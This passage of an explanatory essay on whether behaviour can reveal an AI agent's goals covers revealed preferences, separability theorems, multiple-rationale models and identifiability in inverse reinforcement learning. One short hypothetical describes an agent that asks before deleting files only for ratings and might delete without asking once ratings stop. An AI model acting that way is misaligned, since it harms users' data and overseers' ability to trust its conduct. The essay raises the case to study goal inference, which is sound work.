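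He finds it more plausible to treat a preference as a claim that the agent chooses x in context K. Changing the context then changes the choice, and nobody doubts that contexts have causal influence. But the context must often include what the agent expects. In an example of Guala's, neither Tony nor Vince helps to pay for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony believes that nobody else will contribute, and is sorry that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can say that Tony contributes in contexts where he expects others to contribute, and that Vince never does. But we can guess that Tony would contribute in those contexts before we see him do it, because we know about his regret. Beck argues that Tony's regret is relevant evidence only if we can learn something from it about what motivates Tony.

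Beck has the better case when the question is why a single agent acts as it does, and Vredenburgh concedes much of it. Her own examples of ways to change an agent's disposition include training it with rewards, implanting a belief and implanting a desire, all of which change something inside the agent. Vredenburgh's case is stronger for patterns that many agents produce together. Beck accepts that ignoring the decision mechanism can be a great advantage in models that show how one pattern arises in many different circumstances.

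Beck also claims that mental preferences explain choices in a way that behavioural ones can't. Suppose we observe Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without meetings, and fit a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function summarises the record perfectly, but it is wrong about what produces her choices because it excludes a mechanism that would switch to tea before a meeting. Beck concludes that a utility function becomes informative when we read it as a limit on what the mechanism could be. This is a good argument against treating preferences as summaries of past choices, but a weaker one against treating them as dispositions. Her disposition also covers days that nobody has observed, including days with meetings, so "she always chooses coffee" is a false description of it too.

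### What critics would put in its place

Dietrich and List defend a form of the functionalism that Beck relies on, in which the role of beliefs is to represent the world to the agent and the role of preferences is to motivate its actions.

Their argument for believing in these states comes from scientific practice. Scientists normally accept the things that their best theories require, even before they can detect them. The standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson long before anyone found one. The best theories of economic decision-making require preferences and beliefs, so we should provisionally accept that they exist too. This holds even if all the evidence consists of choices, just as archaeologists use pots and pans to form theories about the people who used them.

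Applied to AI, this argument depends heavily on the word "best". It gives us reason to think that a utility function fitting a language model's answers is real only if the function is part of our best theory of why the model answers as it does. Researchers who can look inside the model may find a better theory, and it might not include anything like a utility function.

Dietrich and List also use one of Sen's examples to show why the dispute matters in practice. A dinner guest can choose between a large, a medium and a small apple, and politely takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices, since he first takes medium over small and then small over medium. He may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or ranking each apple together with the menu it came from. All three explanations fit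 what he did at dinner. They may predict different answers if he were asked about his choice, or different behavior if the host left the room, so a wider range of evidence could distinguish them.

Richard Ngo proposes a different replacement in *On Goal-Models*. A goal-model is like a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", but its contrast with utility functions is clearer. He describes utility functions as "global but shallow" because they give a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features. Goal-models are "local but deep". An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together. She can tell what to change next, even though she may have no idea how to score a mediocre cathedral or how to trade a chance of one design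 against a chance of another. Similarly, a rocket locked on to its target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a mile.

This picture fits some kinds of behaviour better than others. Ngo notes that a school student who wants to run a major company is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and has to compare whole plans first. Utility functions were designed for comparisons between options.

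A comment on Ngo's post compares a goal-model to a program's source code, and a utility function to a table listing the program's output for every input. Anyone with the code can work out the table, at least for a limited range of inputs, but the table doesn't determine the code because many programs produce the same table. Another comment mentions decision transformers, systems that learn to predict the moves in recorded games. To make one play, researchers have it predict the next move on the assumption that the player will win. It plays decently, although it contains no utility function and doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to win. An observer could still fit a utility function to its moves, but would be wrong to infer that the system uses one.

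Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that preferences leave out the reasons for ranking one option above another, so they call "preference" a thin concept. Thick concepts, such as health, humour and beauty, describe a thing as well as evaluating it. Applying one can take complicated reasoning. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

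Suppose someone prefers one letter of reference to another. She may value its honesty or its kindness, and we can't tell which from the preference alone. We need to know which to predict what she will think of a letter that is honest but cruel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it an improvement to enter honesty and kindness as separate features in a utility function. They object, however, that this still assumes people can always weigh one value against another, and that it leaves out why people weigh them as they do. They are writing about people, and whether language models have values in this sense is a separate question. But the problem of predicting new cases is the same for any agent whose choices depend on more than one consideration.

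The claim that revealed preferences explain nothing is therefore too strong. A disposition supports claims about what an agent would do in other circumstances, and when many agents share one, it may be the best explanation of what they do together. The remaining objection is that a disposition can explain a choice without showing which goals produce the disposition. Suppose an AI agent always asks its user before deleting a file. This habit explains why the user's old files are still there. The agent may ask because it aims to protect the data, or because it aims for high ratings and users rate careful agents higher. In the second case, protecting the data is only a means to high ratings. If the ratings stopped, an agent that aimed to protect the data would keep asking, while one that aimed for ratings might start deleting files without asking.

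## What consistent choices can show about the goals behind them

Turning off the ratings is a good test of the agent that asks before deleting files, because the observer suspects two particular goals and knows a situation where they lead to different choices. Usually many more goal structures fit the agent's past choices. Which of them an observer can rule out depends on the options and conditions the agent has faced, and on how many structures the observer is willing to consider.

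### Four agents with the same ranking

The agent in the earlier example can write a report in three ways. Option A scores 4 for accuracy and 1 for speed, B scores 3 for both, and C scores 1 for accuracy and 4 for speed. The agent ranks B first, A second and C third. Several goal structures produce this ranking.

One agent might trade accuracy off against speed by scoring each report as 3 × accuracy + 2 × speed. Another might treat the two as complements and multiply the square of accuracy by speed. A third might prioritize accuracy only up to a point, choosing any report with an accuracy of at least 3 over any report with less, and otherwise choosing the faster one. The table adds a new report, D, which is fast but not very accurate.

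| Report (accuracy, speed) | Weighted sum | Complements | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 1) | 14 | 16 | accurate enough, speed 1 |
| B (3, 3) | 15 | 27 | accurate enough, speed 3 |
| C (1, 4) | 11 | 4 | not accurate enough, speed 4 |
| D (2, 5) | 16 | 20 | not accurate enough, speed 5 |

All three agents rank B over A and A over C, so no number of choices among these reports can distinguish them. But the weighted-sum agent ranks D first, the complements agent ranks it second, and the priority agent ranks it third. A report at (2, 3) would have been a worse test, because the weighted-sum and complements agents would both have ranked it third. It therefore helps to list the candidate goal structures first, then look for options whose ranking depends on the structure.

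Now suppose another agent only wants to deliver as many usable reports as it can each week. It writes 12 + 2 × speed reports. At an accuracy of 4, the highest score, all of them are usable, and each point below 4 makes three of them unusable. The number of usable reports is then

$$12 + 2\times\text{speed} - 3\times(4-\text{accuracy}) = 3\times\text{accuracy} + 2\times\text{speed}$$

This is the same weighted sum, so the usable-reports agent and the weighted-sum agent have the same utility for every possible report. Offering them D, any other new report, or any gamble between reports therefore cannot distinguish them. But the usable-reports agent has a single final goal, and it values accuracy and speed only as means to that goal.

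Suppose the user starts correcting the reports, so that errors no longer make them unusable. The number of usable reports becomes 12 + 2 × speed, which is 14 for A and 20 for C, so the usable-reports agent now chooses C over A. The weighted-sum agent values accuracy for its own sake and still chooses A, which it scores at 14 against 11 for C. An observer can tell these two agents apart only by changing the conditions, and one who had never thought of usability would have no reason to try this change. The problem gets harder in sequential tasks, where most steps are means to something later.

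People often care about the reasons behind a choice even when the behaviour is the same. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) points out that it is illegal to fire an employee out of personal animosity rather than dissatisfaction with her work, though she loses her job either way.

A behaviourist can accept that the two agents differ, since they choose differently once the user corrects errors. But the earlier choices give no reason to prefer one description over the other, because the descriptions differ only in what they imply about conditions not yet tried.

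### When goals add up

Economists have worked out when an agent's ranking of whole options can be broken down into separate contributions. An attribute is any feature that the observer scores, such as accuracy or speed. A group of attributes is separable if the agent ranks options that differ only in those attributes the same way whatever values the other attributes share. For example, if accuracy and speed are separable from cost, an agent that takes report A over report C when both cost 1 credit will also take A over C when both cost 10 credits.

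A utility function is additive if it is a sum with one term for each attribute:

$$U = u_1(\text{accuracy}) + u_2(\text{speed}) + u_3(\text{cost})$$

Additive utility implies separability, because a shared cost adds the same amount to both reports and can't change which is better. In 1960 Gérard Debreu proved a converse for cases where at least three attributes matter to the agent, the attributes vary continuously, and tiny changes to an option never make its rank jump. If every group of attributes is separable from the rest, some additive utility function represents the ranking. Terence Gorman showed in 1968 that one needn't check every group. For example, if accuracy and speed together are separable from cost, and speed and cost together are separable from accuracy, the remaining groups are separable too. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made conditions of this kind a standard tool of decision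 analysis in the 1970s.

Under Debreu's conditions, the choices also determine the individual terms, except for a common unit and a zero point for each. An observer can therefore compare how much different changes in accuracy or speed matter to the agent. The weighted-sum agent, for example, is indifferent between A, at (4, 1), and a report at (2, 4), so a drop in accuracy from 4 to 2 exactly cancels out a rise in speed from 1 to 4. It is also indifferent between (3, 1) and C, at (1, 4), so a drop in accuracy from 3 to 1 is just as bad as one from 4 to 2. The complements agent is also indifferent between A and the report at (2, 4), which both score 16, but it prefers (3, 1), which scores 9, to C, which scores 4. For this agent, the drop from 3 to 1 is worse than the drop from 4 to 2, so a loss of accuracy matters more when the report has less accuracy to begin with.

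The ranking of an agent that multiplies its goals can also be written as a sum, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of positive numbers. The logarithm of accuracy² × speed is 2 × log(accuracy) + log(speed). The priority agent's ranking also fits a sum, in which a report gets its speed score plus 10 points if its accuracy is at least 3. B then gets 13, A gets 11, D gets 5 and C gets 4. Any bonus bigger than the gap between the highest and lowest speed scores would give the same ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine the bonus's size. Debreu's result doesn't cover the priority agent, because its ranking jumps when accuracy reaches 3.

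An additive utility function can fit an agent's choices even if the agent does not add up its goals. The function's terms are straight lines for the weighted-sum agent, flattening curves for the complements agent, and a line and a jump for the priority agent. Some complements fit no sum. For example, if subtitles are only as good as the worse of their words and their timing, better timing improves them when the words are right but not when the words are badly wrong.

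Choices between gambles can show whether an agent adds its goals or multiplies them. In one gamble, a coin toss decides between reports at (4, 3) and (1, 1). In another, it decides between (4, 1) and (1, 3). Both gambles give a 50% chance of each accuracy score and of each speed score, so an agent with additive utility is indifferent. The weighted-sum agent, for example, has an expected utility of 11.5 either way. If the complements agent ranks gambles by the expected value of its product, the gamble that keeps the high scores together is worth 24.5 to it, and the one that splits them is worth 9.5.

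### Testing with a limited record

These theorems assume a complete ranking of infinitely many options, but observers have only a finite list of choices. Suppose reports are scored from 1 to 5 on accuracy and on speed. There are 25 possible reports and 300 pairs of them, but an additive utility function has only ten unknowns, one for each score on each attribute. Whenever the AI chooses one report over another, the chosen report's two values must have a larger sum than the rejected report's. A computer can check whether some set of ten numbers meets all these requirements.

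Suppose an agent takes (2, 3) over (3, 1), and (3, 5) over (4, 3). With u for the accuracy terms and v for the speed terms, this means that

$$u(2)+v(3) > u(3)+v(1) \quad\text{and}\quad u(3)+v(5) > u(4)+v(3)$$

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives u(2) + v(5) > u(4) + v(1), so the agent must choose D over A. If it chooses A, no additive utility function in accuracy and speed fits its choices. With only two attributes, Debreu's theorem requires a condition like this in addition to separability.

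An agent can easily pass the test if the options are badly chosen. For example, no two of the reports A, B and C share a score, so additive utility would fit any ranking of them.

For purchases, the economist Hal Varian published a similar test in 1983. It replaces each of Afriat's inequalities with a separate one for each group of goods, but all the groups in a purchase share the same λ. The research agent passes this test with its purchases of 2 searches and 6 hours on Monday, and 4 searches and 1 hour on Tuesday. If both values of λ are 1, the two extra searches on Tuesday are worth between 2 and 4, and the five extra hours on Monday are worth between 5 and 10. So the agent may value searches and hours separately, but two purchases are weak evidence that it does.

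### The observer supplies the attributes

All of these tests take the attributes as given. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) defines a goal as a condition such that, all else equal, an outcome where it holds is at least as good as one where it doesn't. This definition is a form of separability, and the paper shows that whether a condition meets it depends on which attributes "all else" includes.

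In their example, someone prefers to wear a raincoat when she is out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. She would also rather not be out in the rain and would rather her dog had no fleas. If the attributes are the raincoat, the rain and the fleas, her goals are to stay out of the rain and to have a dog without fleas. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal.

We can replace the rain attribute with two others, "not out in the rain and wearing a raincoat" and "not out in the rain and not wearing one". When she is not out in the rain, putting on the raincoat changes both attributes, so all else is no longer equal. This leaves only comparisons between outcomes where she is out in the rain, and there she prefers the raincoat. Wearing a raincoat is now a goal, although her preferences have not changed. Wellman and Doyle prove that in cases like this, some other set of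 attributes would make going without a raincoat a goal.

More reassuringly, they also prove that if the attributes can occur in every combination, any goal revealed remains a goal however one describes the rest. The dog without fleas passes this test. An observer should therefore prefer attributes that can vary independently, and should try to vary them.

For the raincoat, Wellman and Doyle suggest a conditional goal, such as wearing one when out in the rain, or a more fundamental one, such as staying dry. Staying dry explains the raincoat just as usable reports explained accuracy and speed, but nobody can identify this goal from a list of attributes that doesn't include being dry.

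Inferring choices from goals is also hard. Wellman and Doyle point out that a list of goals determines which of two outcomes is preferred only when one meets every goal that the other meets and they are otherwise the same. If we know only that an agent wants accuracy and speed, we can predict that it will take (3, 3) over (2, 3), but not whether it will take B over A. To predict that, we need to know how strong each goal is and how the goals interact.

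Describing options too coarsely causes other problems. An answer such as "none of these" can stand for different things to different people. *Random Utility with Aggregated Alternatives* (2025) studies such data with random utility models, in which each choice maximises a utility function drawn at random. When some of the options are categories, these models rule out surprisingly few patterns of choice. The paper's simulations show that estimates can also be biased, for instance when a category stands for different things in different menus.

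### Enough goals fit any choices

If no single ranking fits an agent's choices, one possible explanation is that the agent has several goals. A single strict ranking fits the choices from all possible menus exactly when they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if the agent chooses x from a menu, it also chooses x from any smaller menu that contains x. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask how many rankings are needed when this condition fails. They count a set of rankings as an explanation if, for every menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above everything else on the menu.

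One of their examples is a diner who orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings are enough to explain these choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The switch also makes sense, because the diner may take frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the steak is good.

Small details of a rule can determine whether such a switch shows up in the choices. Kalai and colleagues describe two similar rules about morality and self-interest, which can also be applied to reports. Suppose an agent picks the most accurate report, unless that report scores below 2 for speed, in which case it picks the fastest. From B and C it picks B. If we add A, it picks C, because A is now the most accurate report but scores below 2 for speed. No single ranking fits both choices. Suppose instead that an agent picks the most accurate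 report if its accuracy is above 3, and otherwise picks the fastest. This agent also switches between two goals, but all its choices fit the single ranking A, D, C, B.

An observer who can use any number of rankings can explain any choices. With N options, N rankings are enough if each puts a different option first, and Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 are always enough. Suppose the agent doesn't choose option b when everything is available. For each other option, the observer writes a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the agent chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If it chooses b, some option x must be missing from the menu, so the ranking that starts with x puts b above everything available.

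Four reports can form eleven menus of two or more, and there are 20,736 ways to choose one report from each menu. Only 24 of these patterns are consistent with a single ranking. But an observer who writes three rankings after seeing the choices can explain any of the 20,736.

This bound cannot be lowered for any N above 19, because at least one pattern then needs all N − 1 rankings. As N grows, the proportion of patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero. We learn nothing about an agent from finding that 49 rankings explain its choices among 50 options, but we learn a lot if two rankings are enough, because very few patterns are that simple.

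Even the smallest number of rankings that can explain an agent's choices is a poor guide to how many goals it has. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may have only two goals, to eat cake and not to look greedy. But if there are N slices in all, an observer who knows nothing about greed needs log₂N rankings, rounded up, to explain her choices. That is 3 rankings for 8 slices and 10 for 1,000. Explaining a voter who always picks the median of N candidates on a left–right scale takes more than N − 6√N rankings and at most N − √N + 1. With 100 candidates, that is between 41 and 91 rankings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this voter may have two opposed aims and try to balance them. Their method assumes that only one ranking governs each choice, so it is poorly suited to goals that trade off against each other.

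The problem of having too many candidates remains even when every goal contributes to each choice. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) treats an agent as a group of selves, each with its own preferences, and a rule that combines these preferences into a decision. Even if the researcher knows the rule exactly, the theory typically has no testable implications unless she limits the number of selves. The number of selves that guarantees a fit grows linearly with the number of times the choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

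So we learn little from a claim that an AI system has several goals unless someone limits their number, preferably before looking at the choices. Naming the goals and specifying how they combine, as in the example of the reports, would make the claim stronger still.

### Three goals and a cycle

An agent with several goals can also make choices that form a cycle without being confused or making an error. Suppose an agent cares about the accuracy, speed and brevity of a report, and picks whichever of two reports is better on more of these goals.

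| Report | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Report E beats report F on accuracy and brevity, F beats report G on accuracy and speed, and G beats E on speed and brevity. The agent therefore prefers E to F, F to G, and G to E, a cycle that none of its goals would produce alone. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same problem in majority votes in the eighteenth century.

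No utility function for the three reports fits these choices. An observer who assumes that the agent maximises one, with some random error, will treat at least one of the three choices as a mistake. He could discover that he is wrong by repeating the comparisons, since random errors would vary between rounds but this agent would repeat the same cycle. A cycle in a language model's choices is therefore not enough to show that the model has no stable goals. An agent might also decline to rank two reports that are each better on a different goal, and an observer who forced it to choose between them would not see that it had no ranking.

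The majority rule doesn't determine what the agent does when all three reports are available, since each of them loses to another. One proposal, from *Reason-based choice* by de Clippel and Eliaz, treats a person as several selves that bargain with one another and reach a cooperative solution. The paper uses this idea to explain two well-known departures from consistent choice. People tend to choose an option that lies between the others, as B lies between A and C. They also tend to choose an option that is better in every respect than another one on the menu, so adding a slightly worse copy of A might lead them to choose A. Both effects could arise when a person tries to settle a conflict between goals without a single standard for ranking the options.

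### Choices that depend on the menu

Sen's dinner guest takes the medium apple when a large one is also on offer, but takes the small apple when the choice is between the medium and small ones. These choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives and look inconsistent, but both make sense if he has a further goal and wants the biggest apple he can have without taking the largest one on offer.

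One can be too quick to explain a choice by adding a goal. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, recall that when Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain the difference. The planet did not exist, and physicists eventually replaced the theory. An extra goal for the dinner guest could likewise be an invention that protects a mistaken theory of his choices. The goal is more credible if it also predicts other choices, for instance that he won't take the largest slice of cake.

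Dietrich and List propose a framework that makes such extra goals explicit. Instead of ranking options directly, an agent ranks bundles of properties. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being a big banana. Others depend on what else is available, such as being the last banana in the bowl, or describe only the situation, such as whether there is any chocolate. In each situation, or context, the agent cares about some of these properties and ignores the rest. It sees option x in context K as the bundle

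$$x_K = P(x,K)\cap M(K)$$

Here P(x, K) is the set of properties x has in that context, and M(K) is the set of properties the agent cares about there. The agent chooses the option whose bundle ranks highest.

Their example of a polite guest is Pauline, who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and cares about size only after that. Offered two small apples and a big banana, she takes an apple, because the banana is the last one. Offered one small apple and the big banana, she takes the banana, because each fruit is the last of its kind, so size decides. No ranking of small apples and big bananas fits both choices, but a ranking of bundles does if it puts every polite bundle above every impolite one and bigger fruit first within each group.

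William behaves like Pauline until there is chocolate-covered fruit in the bowl. Then he stops caring about manners and takes the biggest fruit. His concerns change with the context, whereas Pauline's stay the same, although one of them depends on the menu. An AI agent like Pauline would bring all its goals to a new situation, while an agent like William might lose one.

To keep observers from inventing such changes freely, Dietrich and List require that an agent care about the same properties in any two contexts that have the same context properties. Someone who says that William's concerns changed must point to a difference in context properties, such as the chocolate.

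Dietrich and List prove that an agent's choices have an explanation of this kind exactly when they meet two conditions. First, the agent treats options alike if they have the same properties in that context. Second, if its past choices show that it ranks an available bundle of properties at least as high as each of the others, it chooses that bundle.

Both conditions depend on the observer's list of properties, as the tests of separability did. If the list included properties such as "being this apple on this menu", the framework could explain any choices. With a sensible list, the framework can predict choices among new options, because these options often combine familiar properties in new ways. Someone who knows how Pauline ranks politeness and size can predict what she will take from a bowl of oranges.

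Several explanations may still fit all the choices. Suppose an assistant's replies are always about as long as the user's message. The assistant may have a constant goal of matching the message's length, or it may aim for 50 words after a 50-word message and 500 words after a 500-word message, with no general interest in matching. Dietrich and List discuss the same ambiguity in people whose choices depend on a reference point, such as the status quo. They regard it as a psychological question whether the agent cares about how options relate to the reference point or whether the reference point changes what the agent cares about.

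They suggest preferring explanations that use few properties and keep those properties the same across contexts. These two criteria can conflict, because an observer can always keep the set of properties constant by including every property on the list, which makes it very large. They also suggest looking beyond choices, to what people say about their reasons or how their brains respond to particular properties. People may be able to report which properties they care about, but they are less likely to know what made them care. If William said that he took the banana because it was big, he might be right and still not know that the chocolate influenced his choice.

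## Whether behaviour can separate ends from means, beliefs and mistakes

The choices discussed so far each took one step. In a longer task, each action reflects both how much the agent values the state it moves into and what it expects to gain afterwards. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and looks for rewards that would make this policy optimal or nearly optimal.

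Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any policy is optimal if all actions in all states earn the same reward. An observer can dismiss this constant reward as easily as the twitching robot's utility function, but a reward that looks like a sensible goal is harder to dismiss.

### One goal that looks like two

Suppose a delivery robot walks from a start through a midpoint to an end, and reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as reward at the step before. Under one reward function, the robot gets 1 for reaching the end and nothing for the midpoint, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under another, it gets 0.45 for reaching the midpoint and 0.5 for reaching the end, so its return is also 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. The first function describes a robot with one goal, for which the midpoint is only a means, while the second seems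 to describe a robot with two goals.

We can turn the first function into the second by potential shaping:

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{state})$$

Here γ is the discount rate, 0.9 in this case, and Φ assigns a number to each state, which must be 0 for any state where the task ends. Setting Φ to 0.5 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere gives the robot's second reward function.

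| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Midpoint to end | 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint back to start | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Staying at the midpoint | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.05 |

The robot gains nothing from the new reward by walking back and forth. A trip to the midpoint and back earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, just as it did before. The same happens on any path, because whatever shaping adds for entering a state is subtracted on the next step. Only −Φ(start) remains, which changes the return of every path from that start by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

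The robot's behaviour fits both descriptions. A fair reason to prefer the first is that a robot that really liked the midpoint wouldn't incur a penalty for leaving it, but that reason comes from our ideas about what goals are like.

### How much a single policy leaves open

Cao and colleagues work out exactly which rewards fit a policy. They assume that the agent likes some variety in its actions, which makes it choose noisily, by the Boltzmann rule described earlier. The observer knows how noisy the agent is, how much it discounts the future, how the environment works and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The rewards that fit are then

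$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, λ is the amount of noise, and the last term is the expected value of the next state. The function v gives the value of each state, meaning the return the agent expects from there on, including its bonus for variety. The observer can choose v freely, and for every choice there is exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy.

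The policy leaves one number per state undetermined. In a grid of 25 squares with four actions in each, there are 100 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 75 independent numbers, and the remaining 25 are the values of the squares.

An observer would need these numbers to separate ends from means. The robot may head for the midpoint because it gets a reward there or because it expects one later. Cao and colleagues say that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume an agent that doesn't look ahead. On that assumption, the robot must be heading for the midpoint because it gets a reward there.

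### Varying the discount rate and the environment

Suppose the robot can also quit at the start for an immediate reward of 0.6. At a discount rate of 0.9, the walk is worth 0.9 under either reward function, so the robot keeps walking. Now suppose a less patient robot, with a discount rate of 0.5, has the same rewards. If only the end is rewarded, the walk is worth 0.5 and the robot quits. If the midpoint is rewarded too, the walk is worth 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 and the robot keeps walking.

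Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Two agents with the same rewards, but with different discount rates or in different environments, determine the rewards up to a constant if the two situations are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equations

$$w(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is the same in all states. T₁ and T₂ are the probabilities of moving from one state to another in the two environments. If some other pair of functions solved the equations, the observer could adjust the two agents' values together without changing either policy.

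Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. An "expert" in this literature is an agent whose behaviour the observer learns from. With |S| states, two experts determine the rewards up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

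The matrix has one block of rows for each action. Its rank is the number of independent constraints that the two policies place on the 2|S| unknown values. The rank is at most 2|S| − 1, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes what an agent does.

If the experts differ only in their discount rates, the condition is simpler. If we subtract the matrix of movements under one action from the matrix for each other action and stack the differences, the result must have rank |S| − 1. Roughly, the agent's actions must make enough difference to where it goes next. The delivery robot has three states, so it meets this condition if it can either advance or stay put, since the differences then have rank 2.

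A deadline can help an observer identify rewards even when there is only one agent. Just before the deadline, the agent's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards because little time remains, while its earlier choices also reflect future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that a single agent's changing policy can determine the rewards up to a constant if the rewards stay the same over time and the observer knows the payoff at the deadline. The agent must also be able to reach every state by the same late step, and its possible sequences of actions must divide its time among the states in enough different ways.

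These results are strong, but they require either two agents known to share a reward function or one agent whose reward function stays the same when its situation changes. AI developers can run copies of the same system in many environments, which nobody can do with a person. It is harder to change how much a trained system discounts the future without also changing its goals.

### What stays hidden

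Some differences in reward never show in behaviour. For example, if a trading agent can't influence whether the market rises or falls, a reward for each day the market rises won't change how it trades. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of experts is not enough to determine the full reward function when some feature of the environment develops independently of everything else, including the agent's actions.

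It also matters whether the robot is rewarded for its actions or for their results. Suppose ice makes half of its attempts to leave the start fail, and quitting is worth 0.85. On dry ground the robot would walk under either reward function. On ice, the walk is worth only about 0.82 if the end alone counts, so the robot quits. If it gets 0.45 for each attempt to step towards the midpoint, the walk is worth about 1.23 and it keeps trying. But if it gets the 0.45 only for arriving there, and rewards for all other steps follow the shaping formula, the walk is again worth about 0.82, so the robot quits and the observer cannot tell this reward function from one where the end alone counts.

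Cao and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also lets rewards depend on the next state. With such rewards, changing the environment can never expose potential shaping if the discount rate stays the same.

This dependence creates a further ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Suppose a robot's shortcut leads through a park that is crowded half the time. Rewards of 2 for an empty park and −2 for a crowded one average out to zero, and so do rewards of −10 for an empty park and 10 for a crowded one, so both pairs fit the robot's choices. During a festival, the park is crowded 90% of the time. The first pair now makes the shortcut worth −1.6, and the second makes it worth 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that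 if such ambiguity remains after learning, the learned reward can imply almost anything about actions whose results have different probabilities in a new environment. In this example, also observing the robot during the festival would distinguish the two pairs.

Comparisons between stretches of behaviour can reveal more than a policy does. Suppose a judge compares the robot's first step with its second, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the robot's rewards. If only the end counts, the rewards are 0 and 1, and she prefers the second step 73% of the time. If the midpoint counts too, they are 0.45 and 0.5, and she prefers it only 51% of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons of this kind between stretches of any length, the judge's choices determine the reward of every possible step. If she compares only complete paths from the start, her choices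 again do not reveal potential shaping, provided Φ is the same for every possible starting state. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise in her choices. Choices without noise reveal less, because they show only which stretch is better and not by how much.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the observer's purpose. Two reward functions related by potential shaping make the same behaviour optimal, so someone who only wants a second robot to do the same job can use either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which rewards that fit two experts produce optimal behaviour in a third environment, even though the true rewards remain unknown. The ambiguity does matter to someone who wants to know whether the robot values the midpoint for its own sake.

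Limiting the candidate rewards helps here as well. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed and battery use, there are fewer unknowns, so weaker evidence can determine them. But the observer has to choose the features, as in the tests of separability. Small errors in estimated probabilities can also change the rank of a matrix, so Rolland and colleagues develop a separate condition for that case.

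### Mistakes and the planner behind them

All these results assume that any mistakes are random. Suppose a robot repeatedly walks into the same glass door. If going round is better by 2 units of utility, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives it about a 12% chance of choosing the door each time. The chance of ten such mistakes in a row is less than one in a billion. An observer who trusts this model will conclude that the robot likes walking into the door. An observer who suspects that the robot can't see glass has to infer both what it wants and how it goes wrong.

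In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem for people. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

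Suppose Alice always orders vegetables instead of ice cream. We would normally say that she wants to be healthy and acts sensibly on that wish. The table lists other pairs of a goal and a way of acting on it that also fit everything she does.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her actual behaviour whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else |
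| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Reversed: acts as the sensible planner would if all rewards changed sign | The negative of her sensible reward function |

In the last pair, Alice wants to ruin her health and consistently fails. All these pairs fit her behaviour even if we know what she would do in every possible situation. So, unlike the ambiguity between the robot's two reward functions, this ambiguity remains however many environments we watch her in.

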